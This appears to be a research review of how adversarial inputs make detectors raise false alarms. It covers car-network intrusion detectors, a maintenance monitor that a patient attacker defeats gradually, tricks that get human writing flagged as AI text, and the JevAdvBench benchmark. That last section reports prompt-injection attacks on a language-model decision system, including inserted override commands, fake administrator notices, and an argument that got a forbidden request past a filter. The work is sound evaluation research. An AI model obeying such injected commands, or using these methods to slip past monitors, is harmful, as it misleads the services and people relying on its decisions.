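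Hossain and Moriano compared a small neural network with four detectors based on decision trees: a single tree, a random forest, extra trees and XGBoost. Their data were 1,551,508 messages from a real car running on a test stand, of which 49,663 belonged to attacks such as faking the speedometer or the reversing lights. They altered the messages with a one-step gradient attack, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD). They computed the changes using a neural network and reused them against the trees, which have no gradients.

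| Detector | False alarms, no attack | False alarms, worst cell | Misses, no attack | Misses, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.21% | 1.4% | 11.2% | 95.4% |
| Random forest | 0.21% | 0.7% | 11.1% | 99.7% |
| Extra trees | 0.21% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 0.21% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 99.2% |
| Neural network | 0.09% | 1.8% | 25.4% | 85.6% |

The columns without an attack cover all the test traffic, while each worst cell comes from a single attack scenario. The table leaves out misses in the scenario that faked the engine temperature. Two detectors missed every altered message in that scenario, but there were only six. The worst miss rates in the table all come from the scenario in which an intruder fakes the signal that the reversing lights are off. The detectors already missed between 43% and 63% of those attack messages before they were altered, so the alterations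 account for only part of each figure.

The detector classifies each message separately, so a seemingly low false-alarm rate of 1.8% would mean nine false alarms a second on a network that carries 500 messages a second.

The attacks may also have been too weak. By the checks of Carlini and colleagues, an attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. But in 28 of the 30 combinations of detector and scenario, the one-step attack and the basic iterative method produced exactly the same number of false alarms, and that number was the same at both budgets. PGD often did better, although it differs from the basic iterative method mainly in starting from a random point. The gradients may have contributed very little, in which case the low rates show little about the detectors.

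The smaller budget can be tested without gradients. Each of the eight bytes can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, so a message has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. A tester could try every version of each message in a harmless sample and count exactly how many of the messages an attacker could get flagged. With five units per byte, a message has up to about 214 million versions, and the tester must again search for the best one.

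In an earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about false alarms. Their attacker recorded normal traffic through a car's diagnostic port, trained a substitute detector on it, and used that detector to design altered messages. They tested two detectors on a different dataset. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, fell from 95% to 38% for one and from 97% to 79% for the other, and they found that forcing false alarms worked particularly well. The low rates in the later study therefore do not represent car networks in general.

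The protocol allows anyone to send the altered messages, and the network does not check who sent them. But some messages carry a counter or checksum among their data bytes, and a receiver may discard a message if these no longer match. Outsiders have trouble identifying these bytes because, as Aloraini and colleagues note, manufacturers keep the meaning of the data confidential. Timing also matters. Hossain and Moriano's detectors ignored it, while *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* describes other work that checked whether an attacker could inject altered data at the right moment.

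The alarms may not be false. Hossain and Moriano labelled a message as malicious if it matched the record of injected attack messages. The attacker they imagine also injects messages, imitating the car's own components. If that attacker changed a byte in a harmless message and injected it, the message would count as malicious under their labelling rule, and an alert about it would be correct.

### An engine that ages too fast

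Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used a limit that comes from the machine itself. *ConfGuard* considers a system that decides when industrial equipment needs maintenance. A model uses the latest sensor data to predict how many cycles of use the machine has left, and an AI agent then orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or nothing. An attacker who can tamper slightly with the sensor data can make a healthy machine look close to failure. The false alarm is an unnecessary maintenance order.

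The obvious safeguard is to reject impossible predictions, such as a negative remaining life. It is of little use, because 20 cycles is a perfectly possible figure for some engine, only not for this one. ConfGuard compares each prediction with the machine's own history. After one cycle of use, the remaining life should be at most one cycle shorter, and it should never go up. The monitor keeps the last 30 predictions it has accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since, and takes the median. It rejects a new prediction f and hands the decision to a human if

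median(fᵢ − jᵢ) − f > τ

where fᵢ is an earlier prediction, jᵢ is its age in cycles, and τ is a tolerance of around 20 cycles. (Similar terms deal with predictions that rise or approach zero.) If the model predicted 110 cycles ten cycles ago, it should now predict about 100, and a prediction of 40 would go to a human.

The main tests used simulated data from 100 jet engines. The first attack was a universal perturbation, one fixed change that the attacker adds to all sensor data. It lowered the predicted life by about 65 cycles on average. With only the check for impossible values, the attack caused a false alarm on every healthy window (the 30 cycles of data behind one prediction). With the time-based check, the success rate fell to 0.142. The monitor also called in a human for every engine before the first harmful order went out.

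The next attacker knew the monitor's rules and lowered the predictions gradually. For each new window, the attacker calculated how far the prediction could drop without being rejected and stayed within that limit. Each accepted prediction joined the history, so the next drop started from a lower point. The attack caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor did not stop it on any engine before harm was done. The 63.8% is an upper bound, because Arunkumar and colleagues let this attacker choose any prediction within the range that tampering could reach.

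They claim only that the check limits how far an attacker can move the prediction in one step, because the second result doesn't support a broader claim. If they had reported only the first attack, they could have claimed that the check stops most forced false alarms. A covert attacker who starts from a healthy engine needs at least four windows to cause a false alarm. This gives the operator some time and leaves a suspicious downward trend in the records, but it does not prevent the false alarm.

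Allowing for a patient attacker also changes the comparison between ConfGuard and other defences. A standard statistical outlier detector stopped the universal perturbation completely, but an attacker who knew its threshold caused false alarms on 50.4% of healthy windows. The corresponding figure for ConfGuard's check, highlighted in the paper's abstract, was 4.6%, but this assumes an attacker who gets one window and faces a clean history. A patient attacker can raise ConfGuard's figure to as much as 63.8%, but gains nothing extra against the outlier detector, which judges each window separately. The two tests differ too much for an exact ranking, but ConfGuard's clear lead holds only against an attacker with a single try.

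Making the check stricter did not help much. In a version with a shorter history, Arunkumar and colleagues let the monitor send 16.5% of clean windows to a human, up from 3%, and the patient attacker's success fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%. Updating the history only at inspections helped more, because the attacker could not shift it in between. This brought the 63.8% down to 48.0% with inspections every 25 cycles, but with inspections every 50 cycles the rate was 65.5%, because the reference was out of date by then.

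The monitor can raise false alarms of its own by calling a human needlessly. It called one for 2.7% of windows on clean data, but for 96.1% of queries when an attacker set out to trigger calls. Rusert's RedHerring attack used the same trick on the website moderator. Arunkumar and colleagues put each call at $45 for half an hour of a planner's time, so the attack costs about $43 per decision, compared with $6.90 in normal operation. They offer no defence, but point out that so many calls would at least make the attack obvious.

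### Protocol rules, numerical distance and physical plausibility

Protocol rules are the easiest of these limits to check, because the tester can send the message and see whether the server accepts it. But acceptance guarantees very little about the message's meaning. An MQTT server will accept a false temperature reading as readily as a padded one, so the tester needs a separate argument that the message is still harmless. That argument is simple for trailing spaces, but an outsider may not be able to make it for a byte of unknown meaning in a car.

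Numerical distance is the only one of the three that can easily be set to different sizes, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. Whether it corresponds to a difference in meaning depends on the data, and Hossain and Moriano do not claim that it does for the bytes in a car's messages.

Physical plausibility comes closest to meaning because it concerns the state of the machine. Checking it requires a law that the machine obeys, and such laws are scarce. Arunkumar and colleagues say that their method does not carry over to models that predict only whether a machine will fail, since any probability between 0 and 1 is physically possible. A plausibility rule must also cover a long enough period. A loss of 20 cycles of life in one cycle of use may pass as a prediction error, but four such losses in a row are not believable. The monitor accepted all four because it examined them one at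 a time.

None of these limits determines whether an alert about an intruder's harmless message is a mistake. In Ahsan and Liu's scenario, the padded packets come from a sensor that an attacker has taken over. An analyst who opens a packet, finds an ordinary temperature reading and closes the case might have found the attacker by asking why the thermometer had started adding hundreds of spaces to its reports.

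## AI-text detectors: human writing altered until it is flagged

Unicode includes a "zero-width space", a character that takes up no room. If someone inserts one next to every letter of a student's essay, the essay looks unchanged, much as the extra spaces in Ahsan and Liu's attack left the sensor's reading intact. But a detector of AI-written text processes the characters, not their appearance, so its score can change a great deal, and the student may be accused of cheating. Because false accusations do harm, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) opposed any use of these detectors for discipline or punishment in *RAID*, a large benchmark for them.

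### How the detectors score a text

Most of these detectors use a language model, a program that estimates how probable each next word is, given the words before it. Machine writing consists largely of words to which such a program gives a high probability, while people choose improbable words more often. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

S(x) = (1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

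Here x₁ to x_T are the text's tokens (words or word fragments). The closer this log-likelihood is to zero, the more the text resembles machine writing.

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors. Four were log-likelihood; log-rank, which uses each token's place in the model's ranking of candidates; Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models; and Lastde, which treats the probabilities as a time series. Three more were versions of Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's log-likelihood with the value expected under the model, each run on a language model of a different size. The other two, RADAR and a classifier built on the RoBERTa model, were trained on examples of human and machine writing.

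### The same attacks on human and machine text

Earlier tests had mostly altered machine text to see whether it could escape detection. RAID also contains altered human documents (its 6,287,820 texts are 523,985 human and machine originals in twelve versions each), but Dugan and colleagues reported accuracy only on the machine text. Shill and Nandi applied every attack to both human and machine text. From RAID they took 1,440 human and 720 machine documents, in eight genres ranging from news to recipes, with all eleven of its attacks. They took the same numbers from the corpus that Wu, Zhan and colleagues introduced in *DetectRL* (2024), and used its six attacks plus zero-width insertion. With nine detectors, this gave 99 combinations of detector and attack on RAID and 63 on DetectRL.

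Each attack has a single budget, stated as the share of possible edits that it makes. The zero-width attack fills every available position. The homoglyph attack replaces every letter that has a look-alike in another alphabet, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one. The capitalisation attack changes only 5% of words. Dugan and colleagues chose these shares by inspecting the results and keeping the edits inconspicuous. Inspection shows whether a reader would notice the edits, but not whether the text still counts as human writing. Text altered with zero-width spaces or homoglyphs clearly does, since every word stays the same. As with Ahsan and Liu's padding, testing a single budget doesn't show how few invisible characters would be enough to get the text flagged. The minimum matters because copying and pasting can introduce a few stray characters, while somebody would have to fill every position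 deliberately.

Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold for 1% false alarms on one half of the clean human documents and checked it on the other half. Over the nine detectors, 1.1% of the held-out documents triggered a false alarm on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL. Binoculars, for example, flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human documents (0.8%), but 886 of 1,440 (61.5%) after zero-width insertion. A poorly fitted threshold can't explain this increase, since the false alarm rate on clean documents was close to the 1% target.

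They also avoided mislabelled data in one of DetectRL's ready-made test sets, where they found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human were machine-written. A tester who used that set would have counted correct detections as false alarms.

### AUROC, one-sided and two-sided

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Let h and m be random human and machine texts, and let hₐ and mₐ be random texts of each kind after attack a. Then

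one-sided AUROC = P(S(mₐ) > S(h))

two-sided AUROC = P(S(mₐ) > S(hₐ))

The one-sided version, the usual one, assumes that nobody ever alters human writing.

On clean RAID text, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752. Inserting zero-width spaces into only the machine texts raised this to 0.996 (the one-sided figure), but with the human texts altered too, it was 0.576 (the two-sided figure). At the fixed threshold, the detector flagged 95% of the altered machine texts and 98% of the altered human ones, so it was in effect detecting the zero-width spaces.

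The probable cause is that the invisible characters form a regular pattern. Once an invisible character has followed every letter for a while, the language model gives the next one a probability close to 1, and these near-certain tokens raise the average of any text. Shill and Nandi measured such shifts in units of the gap between the average clean human score and the average clean machine score. In their example, zero-width insertion raised human text by 2.3 gaps and machine text by 1.4. If the clean averages are 0 for human text and 1 for machine text, the altered averages are 2.3 and 2.4, which are close together and well above the clean machine average.

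By the one-sided measure, the attack seemed to improve the detector in 39 of the 162 cells, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. The two-sided test showed no significant gains and 93 significant losses.

The two-sided AUROC is the better of the two measures, but it can't replace a count of false alarms because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack raises the scores of human and AI texts together, their order stays the same while human texts cross the threshold. This happened when Shill and Nandi tested Fast-DetectGPT, running on GPT-2 XL, on texts paraphrased by the program DIPPER. The detector's two-sided AUROC was 0.74, not significantly below the 0.76 it scored on unaltered texts, but it flagged 15% of human documents, up from 1%.

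AUROC can mislead about misses as well. Under the same paraphrasing attack, the one-sided AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of machine texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform. The lowest scores rose above those of many human texts, which raised the AUROC, but some of the highest fell below the detection threshold. In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) also object to AUROC because it gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including rates so high that nobody would use the detector.

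The two-sided test also doesn't represent the worst case, because it makes the same change to both kinds of text, whereas Chen and colleagues pushed each kind of image towards the wrong answer. Someone hiding machine text would choose a different attack from someone framing a human writer. The log-likelihood detector flags 98% of human texts with zero-width spaces but only 9% of machine texts with some words replaced by synonyms. If a test combined these two sets, a human text would score as more machine-like than a machine text at least 89% of the time (0.98 × 0.91), so the AUROC would be at most about 0.11.

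### Fixed and refitted thresholds

Wu and colleagues added spelling mistakes and word substitutions to human documents and compared them with unaltered machine text. The AUROC of log-likelihood rose from 0.893 to 0.995, and they suggested that such changes could even help detection. In the more usual test, which alters only the machine text, the same kind of attack lowered the AUROC to 0.355. When Shill and Nandi made these changes to both kinds of text from the same corpus, the AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, close to the clean 0.91. The same family of attacks therefore appears to harm the detector, help it or barely affect it, depending on which texts the tester alters.

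Wu and colleagues also chose a new threshold for each condition, using a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of machine texts flagged − share of human texts flagged

They used the threshold that made J largest. This is a sensible way to measure how well a detector could do if its operator knew about the alterations in advance, but like any refitted threshold, it hides the false alarms that a detector already in use would raise. In the DIPPER example, a tester who refitted the threshold to flag 1% of the rewritten human texts would have reported a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 15%. The higher threshold would also have let more machine text through. An operator cannot refit in this way without knowing which texts have been altered, and with that knowledge could deal with the alteration directly.

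Ayoobi and colleagues insist that a detector in real use needs a threshold fixed in advance, but their proposed stability score uses a separate threshold for each scenario, the one with the largest J, and measures how much the false-alarm rate varies across these thresholds. If an attack raised all of a detector's scores by the same amount, the detector would therefore get a perfect stability score, even if it now flagged everyone at its original threshold.

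### Why an average over attacks misleads

The table gives the share of human documents in RAID that each detector flagged under four of the attacks, at a threshold set to flag 1% of clean human text.

| Detector | Zero-width spaces | Homoglyphs | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
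| Lastde | 10% | 71% | 0% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0% | 70% | 0% | 7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0% | 13% | 0% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 2% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| RADAR | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The log-likelihood detector's false-alarm rate is 98% for one attack and 1% or less for each of the other ten. The average, about 9%, understates the danger because attackers can choose the most effective attack. Across both corpora, a detector flagged more than half of the altered human documents in only 8 of the 162 cells, all involving zero-width spaces or homoglyphs.

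Synonym substitution shows why tests should report misses separately from false alarms. It changed about a fifth of the words in a typical document and cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. But the seven detectors based on word probabilities flagged at most 0.3% of the altered human documents, fewer than before the attack. Replacing a word with a less likely synonym makes any text look more human, and it affects machine text most because machine text contains more high-probability words. Averaging the harm done by synonyms and zero-width spaces would therefore mix an attack that hides machine writing with one that gets human writing flagged.

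A detector's false-alarm rate can depend on the language model it runs on, so the detector's name alone does not identify a result. On GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the human documents containing zero-width spaces. When Shill and Nandi reran it on a pair of 7-billion-parameter Falcon models, the default in its reference implementation, it flagged 99.9%. The Falcon version was also better at separating clean texts, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.828. They conclude that stronger detectors produce more false accusations, but the homoglyph results don't fit that rule, because the weakest version, on the small GPT-2 model, flagged 70% of human documents, against 1% on GPT-Neo and 23% on Falcon. How each model splits unfamiliar characters into tokens may matter more than how strong the detector is.

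The low rates in the table are weak evidence of robustness. Dugan and colleagues designed the attacks for someone who knows nothing about the detector and cannot practise on it. But anyone can download GPT-Neo, and an attacker could then try other invisible characters, or other arrangements of them, until the score crossed the threshold. RADAR looks like the safest of the nine detectors on longer texts, but when Shill and Nandi cut human documents to 50 words, it flagged 61% of them at the same threshold, while Fast-DetectGPT stayed at 1%. An operator who used RADAR on exam answers or social media posts would get these false alarms without any attacker.

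### Failures that clean-up can repair

Invisible characters are easy to remove. Shill and Nandi wrote a clean-up routine that deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and applies a standard Unicode conversion to turn variant characters into their plain forms. It exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width spaces. With the threshold unchanged, the log-likelihood detector's false-alarm rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%, and every detector again caught as much machine text as it had before the attack.

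A list of failure cells should therefore state whether each failure can be repaired, and how. An operator who read only the 98.5% figure might abandon a detector that needs one more line of code, while one who read only the 1.0% figure might use the detector without the clean-up. Readers also need this information to compare studies, since two laboratories could report 98.5% and 1.0% for the same detector and attack.

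Homoglyphs are harder to repair than the RAID results suggest. The table of 47 pairs covers the characters that RAID's attack uses, and it reversed 99.3% of those substitutions. On DetectRL, where the attack draws on other characters, it reversed only 61.8%. An attacker who had seen the table would use look-alikes that it leaves out. The Unicode organisation publishes a list of 1,861 entries that closes most of the gap, but using it altered 15% of the clean RAID documents and raised the rate of false alarms on clean human text for four of the nine detectors.

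A character table cannot undo changes in wording. Shill and Nandi instead paraphrased each document five times and scored the paraphrases, reasoning that an attacker cannot control what a paraphraser will write. On clean text, this lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser overwrote the differences the detector relies on.

Newer detectors raise fewer false alarms on clean text. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-made ideas in long documents, reports that the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram 4 also caught 99.6% of machine texts containing zero-width spaces. That detection rate alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because log-likelihood caught 95% of such texts while also flagging 98% of human texts containing them. The detector that *IdeaLens* introduces removes these characters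 before scoring, which should keep them from affecting the results for either human or machine text.

### When a machine has edited the words

After clean-up, most of the remaining false alarms come from attacks in which a machine rewrites the text. Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-Neo flagged 20% of human documents after DIPPER paraphrased them. On DetectRL, RADAR flagged 37% of human documents that had been machine-translated into Chinese and back into English. Shill and Nandi count all of these as false alarms. But DIPPER is a language model, and it changed 96% of the word positions in a typical document, so its output could reasonably be classed as machine-written.

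It is harder to decide what to do about light editing. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, collected 300 human texts from before language models came into wide use and had five models polish them, discarding results that strayed too far from the original meaning. In one sample, a diary entry, the edits mostly add commas and capital letters. The detector GLTR flagged 6.83% of the original texts and 40.87% of the versions with "extremely minor" improvements by GPT-4o. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 42.56% of the texts lightly polished by Llama 2, an older model.

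These percentages are not comparable with those of Shill and Nandi. Saha and Feizi kept each threshold fixed, but they chose the one that gave the best overall accuracy, so the false-alarm rates of their twelve detectors on unaltered text ranged from 0% to 24%. They also set the budget only by instructing a language model, and the wording of the instruction was a poor guide to how much the model changed. They measured the changes by the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two versions. GPT-4o's "extremely minor" edits scored 0.20, about the same as when they told it to change exactly 10% of the words (0.21). Llama 3.1's "extremely minor" edits were half as large as GPT-4o's.

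Whether such a flag is false depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. Flagging a human-written essay that AI has polished is correct if the school forbids any use of AI, but it is a false alarm if the school forbids only essays drafted by AI. Saha and Feizi raise this question and recommend labels that reflect the degree of AI involvement. Reviewers can check the label of each altered input, as in the benchmark JevAdvBench, but they first need a rule for deciding which labels are correct.

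Some detectors perform poorly however the dispute over labels is settled. A detector that responded to the machine's contribution should flag more texts as the polishing gets heavier. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 6% of the originals, 10.07% of the texts in which a model was asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.59% of those in which it was asked to change 75%. It therefore missed about 90% of these polished texts if any AI polishing is banned, and if light polishing is allowed, it wrongly flagged lightly polished texts more often than the originals.

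Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, measured how much a detector's results depend on how the texts are labelled. They scored a collection that included human drafts edited by AI and AI drafts reworked to sound human. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.89 when they labelled each text by who wrote the first draft, but 0.66 when they used the same scores and labelled each text by whether the final wording was human or machine. With false alarms limited to 5%, the detector caught 62% of the AI texts under the first labelling and 7% under the second.

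## JevAdvBench: checking that an altered input keeps its correct answer

People can disagree about whether an essay still counts as human writing after a language model has polished it. Other alterations clearly change the correct answer. If an attacker takes the message "See you on Saturday" and adds a sentence about bringing a knife, a threat filter should flag it. A tester who only compared the filter's answers before and after the change would wrongly report a false alarm.

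Auditing the budget guards against this. The tester needs to measure the inputs that the attack actually produced and confirm that they stay within the stated budget. This limit check is needed in addition to the label check, which confirms that the correct answer stays the same, and the feasibility check, which confirms that a real attacker could make the change.

Skipping the limit check has led to a wrong published result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examined an attack that had apparently reduced an image classifier's accuracy to almost zero while changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. The code enforced the limit correctly within each round, but it started every new round from the altered image instead of the original, so the changes added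 up. In Fort's rerun, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 16/255 after two and about 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. Even experienced researchers can make this mistake, since one of the attack's four authors was Carlini, who had led the guide to testing defences. The authors acknowledged the error.

Comparing each finished image with its original would have caught the error. With the limit enforced, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy under attack. Fort, who had co-designed the defence, tested a stronger version of it than the one originally attacked, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the bug.

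### Budgets that change what people see

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to test whether changes within a numerical budget leave the correct answer the same. For each digit, they found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it without exceeding the budget. They then showed the results to 40 people and counted a label as changed if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new one.

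The correct label changed for 21 of 100 images at a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, and for 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand at the 0.4 budget, the correct label changed for 88% of them. These budgets are far larger than the 8/255 common for photographs, but researchers had been using them to measure progress on MNIST.

One defence was mathematically proved to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues had altered automatically at that budget, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched those of human viewers on only 63% of these images and on 12% of the hand-altered ones. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label was still the right one.

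The same reasoning applies to a detector. Write ε*(x) for the smallest change that gives a harmless input x a different correct answer. A tester can safely use a budget ε for that input only if

ε < ε*(x)

With a larger budget, an attack can produce some inputs that are really harmful. The test would count correct detections of these inputs as false alarms, so it would score a detector that misses them above one that catches them.

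A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is impractical to construct. It would place every input with the same correct answer as x closer to x than any input with a different answer. Anyone who had it could classify new inputs by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original classification problem.

Later work found the problem at ordinary budgets too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255 and showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of images attacked this way no longer fit their original label. The classifier got 74% of the attacked images right, so a good part of the remaining 26% may not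 have been errors. Fort saw something similar at a lecture, where the audience picked the same wrong label as the classifier for two images altered within the budget, though two images and a short list of possible answers are weak evidence. Both cases involved classifiers built to resist attack, and fooling such a classifier often requires changing features that people also rely on. The label check therefore matters more as detectors improve.

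### Text attacks after a check on meaning

A reader can see every substituted word in an altered text, so text has no equivalent of an invisible change in brightness. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a favourable film review, and the classifier then reasonably called the review negative. People rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

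Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set limits on two automatic similarity scores, one for the swapped words and one for the whole sentence. They set each limit at the score where people, on average, agreed that the meaning had survived. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. With these limits built into the stronger-rated attack, TextFooler, its success rate on IMDB film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Across five datasets, the fall ranged from 71 to 88 percentage points. The limits on meaning accounted for most of the fall. On one set of reviews, dropping the grammar check raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while dropping the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

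The low rates show that most of the original success depended on lax limits. They do not prove that the classifiers are robust, since strict automatic cut-offs also reject some good synonyms. Lax limits had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both attacks, the other attack's search method succeeded more often, at 12.0% against 10.6%.

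In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the expected answer for 88.78% of the original texts but only 71.86% of the altered ones. For five of the nine attacks tested, more than a quarter of the altered texts misled them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers replaced words by hand, and under similar limits their texts were about as natural and grammatical as a program's.

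Changing an input can change its correct answer even when the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct answer. Similarly, if a program paraphrases a human essay, the correct label may no longer be "human-written", even if the meaning is preserved.

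### How JevAdvBench attacks a decision

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a label check to thousands of altered texts. They tested typed decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. These models read content, such as a customer's message, and return the probability that a statement is true, one of several options, or a level on a scale. Online services use them to moderate posts or sort support requests, and often act on a confident answer without consulting a person. The main target was Jev, a model from TypeSafe.

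The benchmark has 862 questions and twelve kinds of attack in four families:

- Linguistic attacks reword the content by changing characters, words or sentences.
- Contextual attacks add text that favours an answer without commanding it, such as background information, somebody's opinion or a flawed argument.
- Hijacking attacks insert a command, sometimes disguised as a notice from an administrator.
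- Structural attacks reorder the options or the evidence, or add wrong options that closely resemble the right one.

For most attacks, a second language model proposes up to 24 edits at a time. The attacker sends each one to Jev, measures how far the answer moved, and uses the results to guide the next batch. The search ends when Jev is clearly wrong or the attack has used up its query budget, which ranges from 64 to 1,024 trials. On a sample of 465 combinations of question and attack, the first proposal alone changed 13.1% of Jev's correct answers, while the full search changed 43.2%.

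A query budget limits how many queries an attacker can make, but not how much each attack can alter the input. Separate rules govern the alterations. Character edits may not change digits, for example, and contextual and hijacking attacks that write into the content add between 30 and 180 words. A 180-word passage can easily contain a fact that changes the correct answer. The program that proposes the edits is instructed to avoid this, but the search doesn't enforce the instruction, so Hu and colleagues reviewed the results afterwards.

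The review kept 5,586 of 7,802 altered questions, or 72%. The table shows how this share varied and lists the attack success rate on Jev before and after the review. The table omits the two reordering attacks, which preserve the correct answer by construction.

| Alteration | Query budget | Kept by the review | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1,024 | 603 of 822 (73%) | 41.2% | 24.1% |
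| Synonyms | 256 | 571 of 822 (69%) | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Sentence paraphrase | 64 | 739 of 796 (93%) | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant background | 96 | 370 of 860 (43%) | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| Third party's opinion | 96 | 580 of 860 (67%) | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Flawed argument | 96 | 595 of 858 (69%) | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Command to override the task | 96 | 597 of 862 (69%) | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Fake administrator's notice | 96 | 769 of 860 (89%) | 86.1% | 86.1% |
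| Command attached to a wrong option | 96 | 288 of 298 (97%) | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Near-miss options | 64 | 67 of 357 (19%) | 38.4% | 8.3% |

Paraphrasing a sentence rarely changes the correct answer, but adding supposedly irrelevant background often does, because it tends to introduce facts relevant to the question. The near-miss options were mostly invalid because many of them restated the correct option. Without the review, this attack would have looked more than four times as successful as it was.

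Across all the attacks, 46.3% of Jev's correct answers became wrong. Jev sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues also sent the unaltered questions again, and 0.17% of those answers were wrong. Chance variation therefore explains almost none of the attacks' success.

These figures cover wrong decisions in general, and Hu and colleagues do not report false alarms separately. Their one test on a working service produced a miss, in which an added argument got a forbidden request past a filter that had blocked it before. Their closest measure of the harm false alarms do is the share of cases the attacks pushed onto human reviewers. If a service acts only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the attacks would send 41.3% of previously confident, correct cases to a person, much as Rusert's attack wasted the moderator's time.

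### How discarding invalid inputs changes the rate

Suppose that an attack alters 100 harmless messages, none of which the detector flagged before, and that the detector now flags 60 of them. Reviewers find that the alteration made 40 of the 100 messages harmful, 30 of them among the flagged messages and 10 among the rest. A tester could report any of these figures:

- Without a review, the success rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
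- If the tester discards all 40 invalid messages, 30 of the remaining 60 are false alarms, which gives 50%.
- If the tester counts the invalid messages as failed attacks, the rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%.
- If the reviewers look only at flagged messages, they discard 30 and leave the other 10 invalid ones in place, and the rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%.

The 50% figure measures how often the detector flags messages that really are harmless, while the 30% figure measures how often this attack caused a real false alarm. Discarding invalid messages can also raise the rate. If all 40 invalid messages had been unflagged, removing them would have left 60 false alarms out of 60 messages.

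For Jev, the overall success rate was 55.1% before the review, 46.3% after it, and 32.3% if the discarded questions are counted as failures. Hu and colleagues' review partly resembles the last case in the invented example. After a lenient first pass over all the altered questions that needed review, they applied stricter criteria only to those that had fooled at least one model. They correctly reasoned that an invalid question inflates the success rate only if it fools a model, but an invalid question that fools no model lowers the rate. If an edit changes the right answer and the model keeps the old one, the model is wrong, like the digit classifiers that ignored meaningful changes, but the benchmark counts its answer as correct.

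The selective review also makes the attacks harder to compare. If an attack fools more models, more of its questions must meet the strict criteria, so the share of questions kept depends on how successful the attack was as well as how often it preserved the correct answer.

### Who decides whether the answer is still correct

The reviewers were AI models. The first pass, in which DeepSeek Flash voted three times on each question, removed 890 questions. The strict pass removed another 1,191, each after OpenAI's GPT-6.1 confirmed the verdict. A mechanical rule removed 135 near-miss options.

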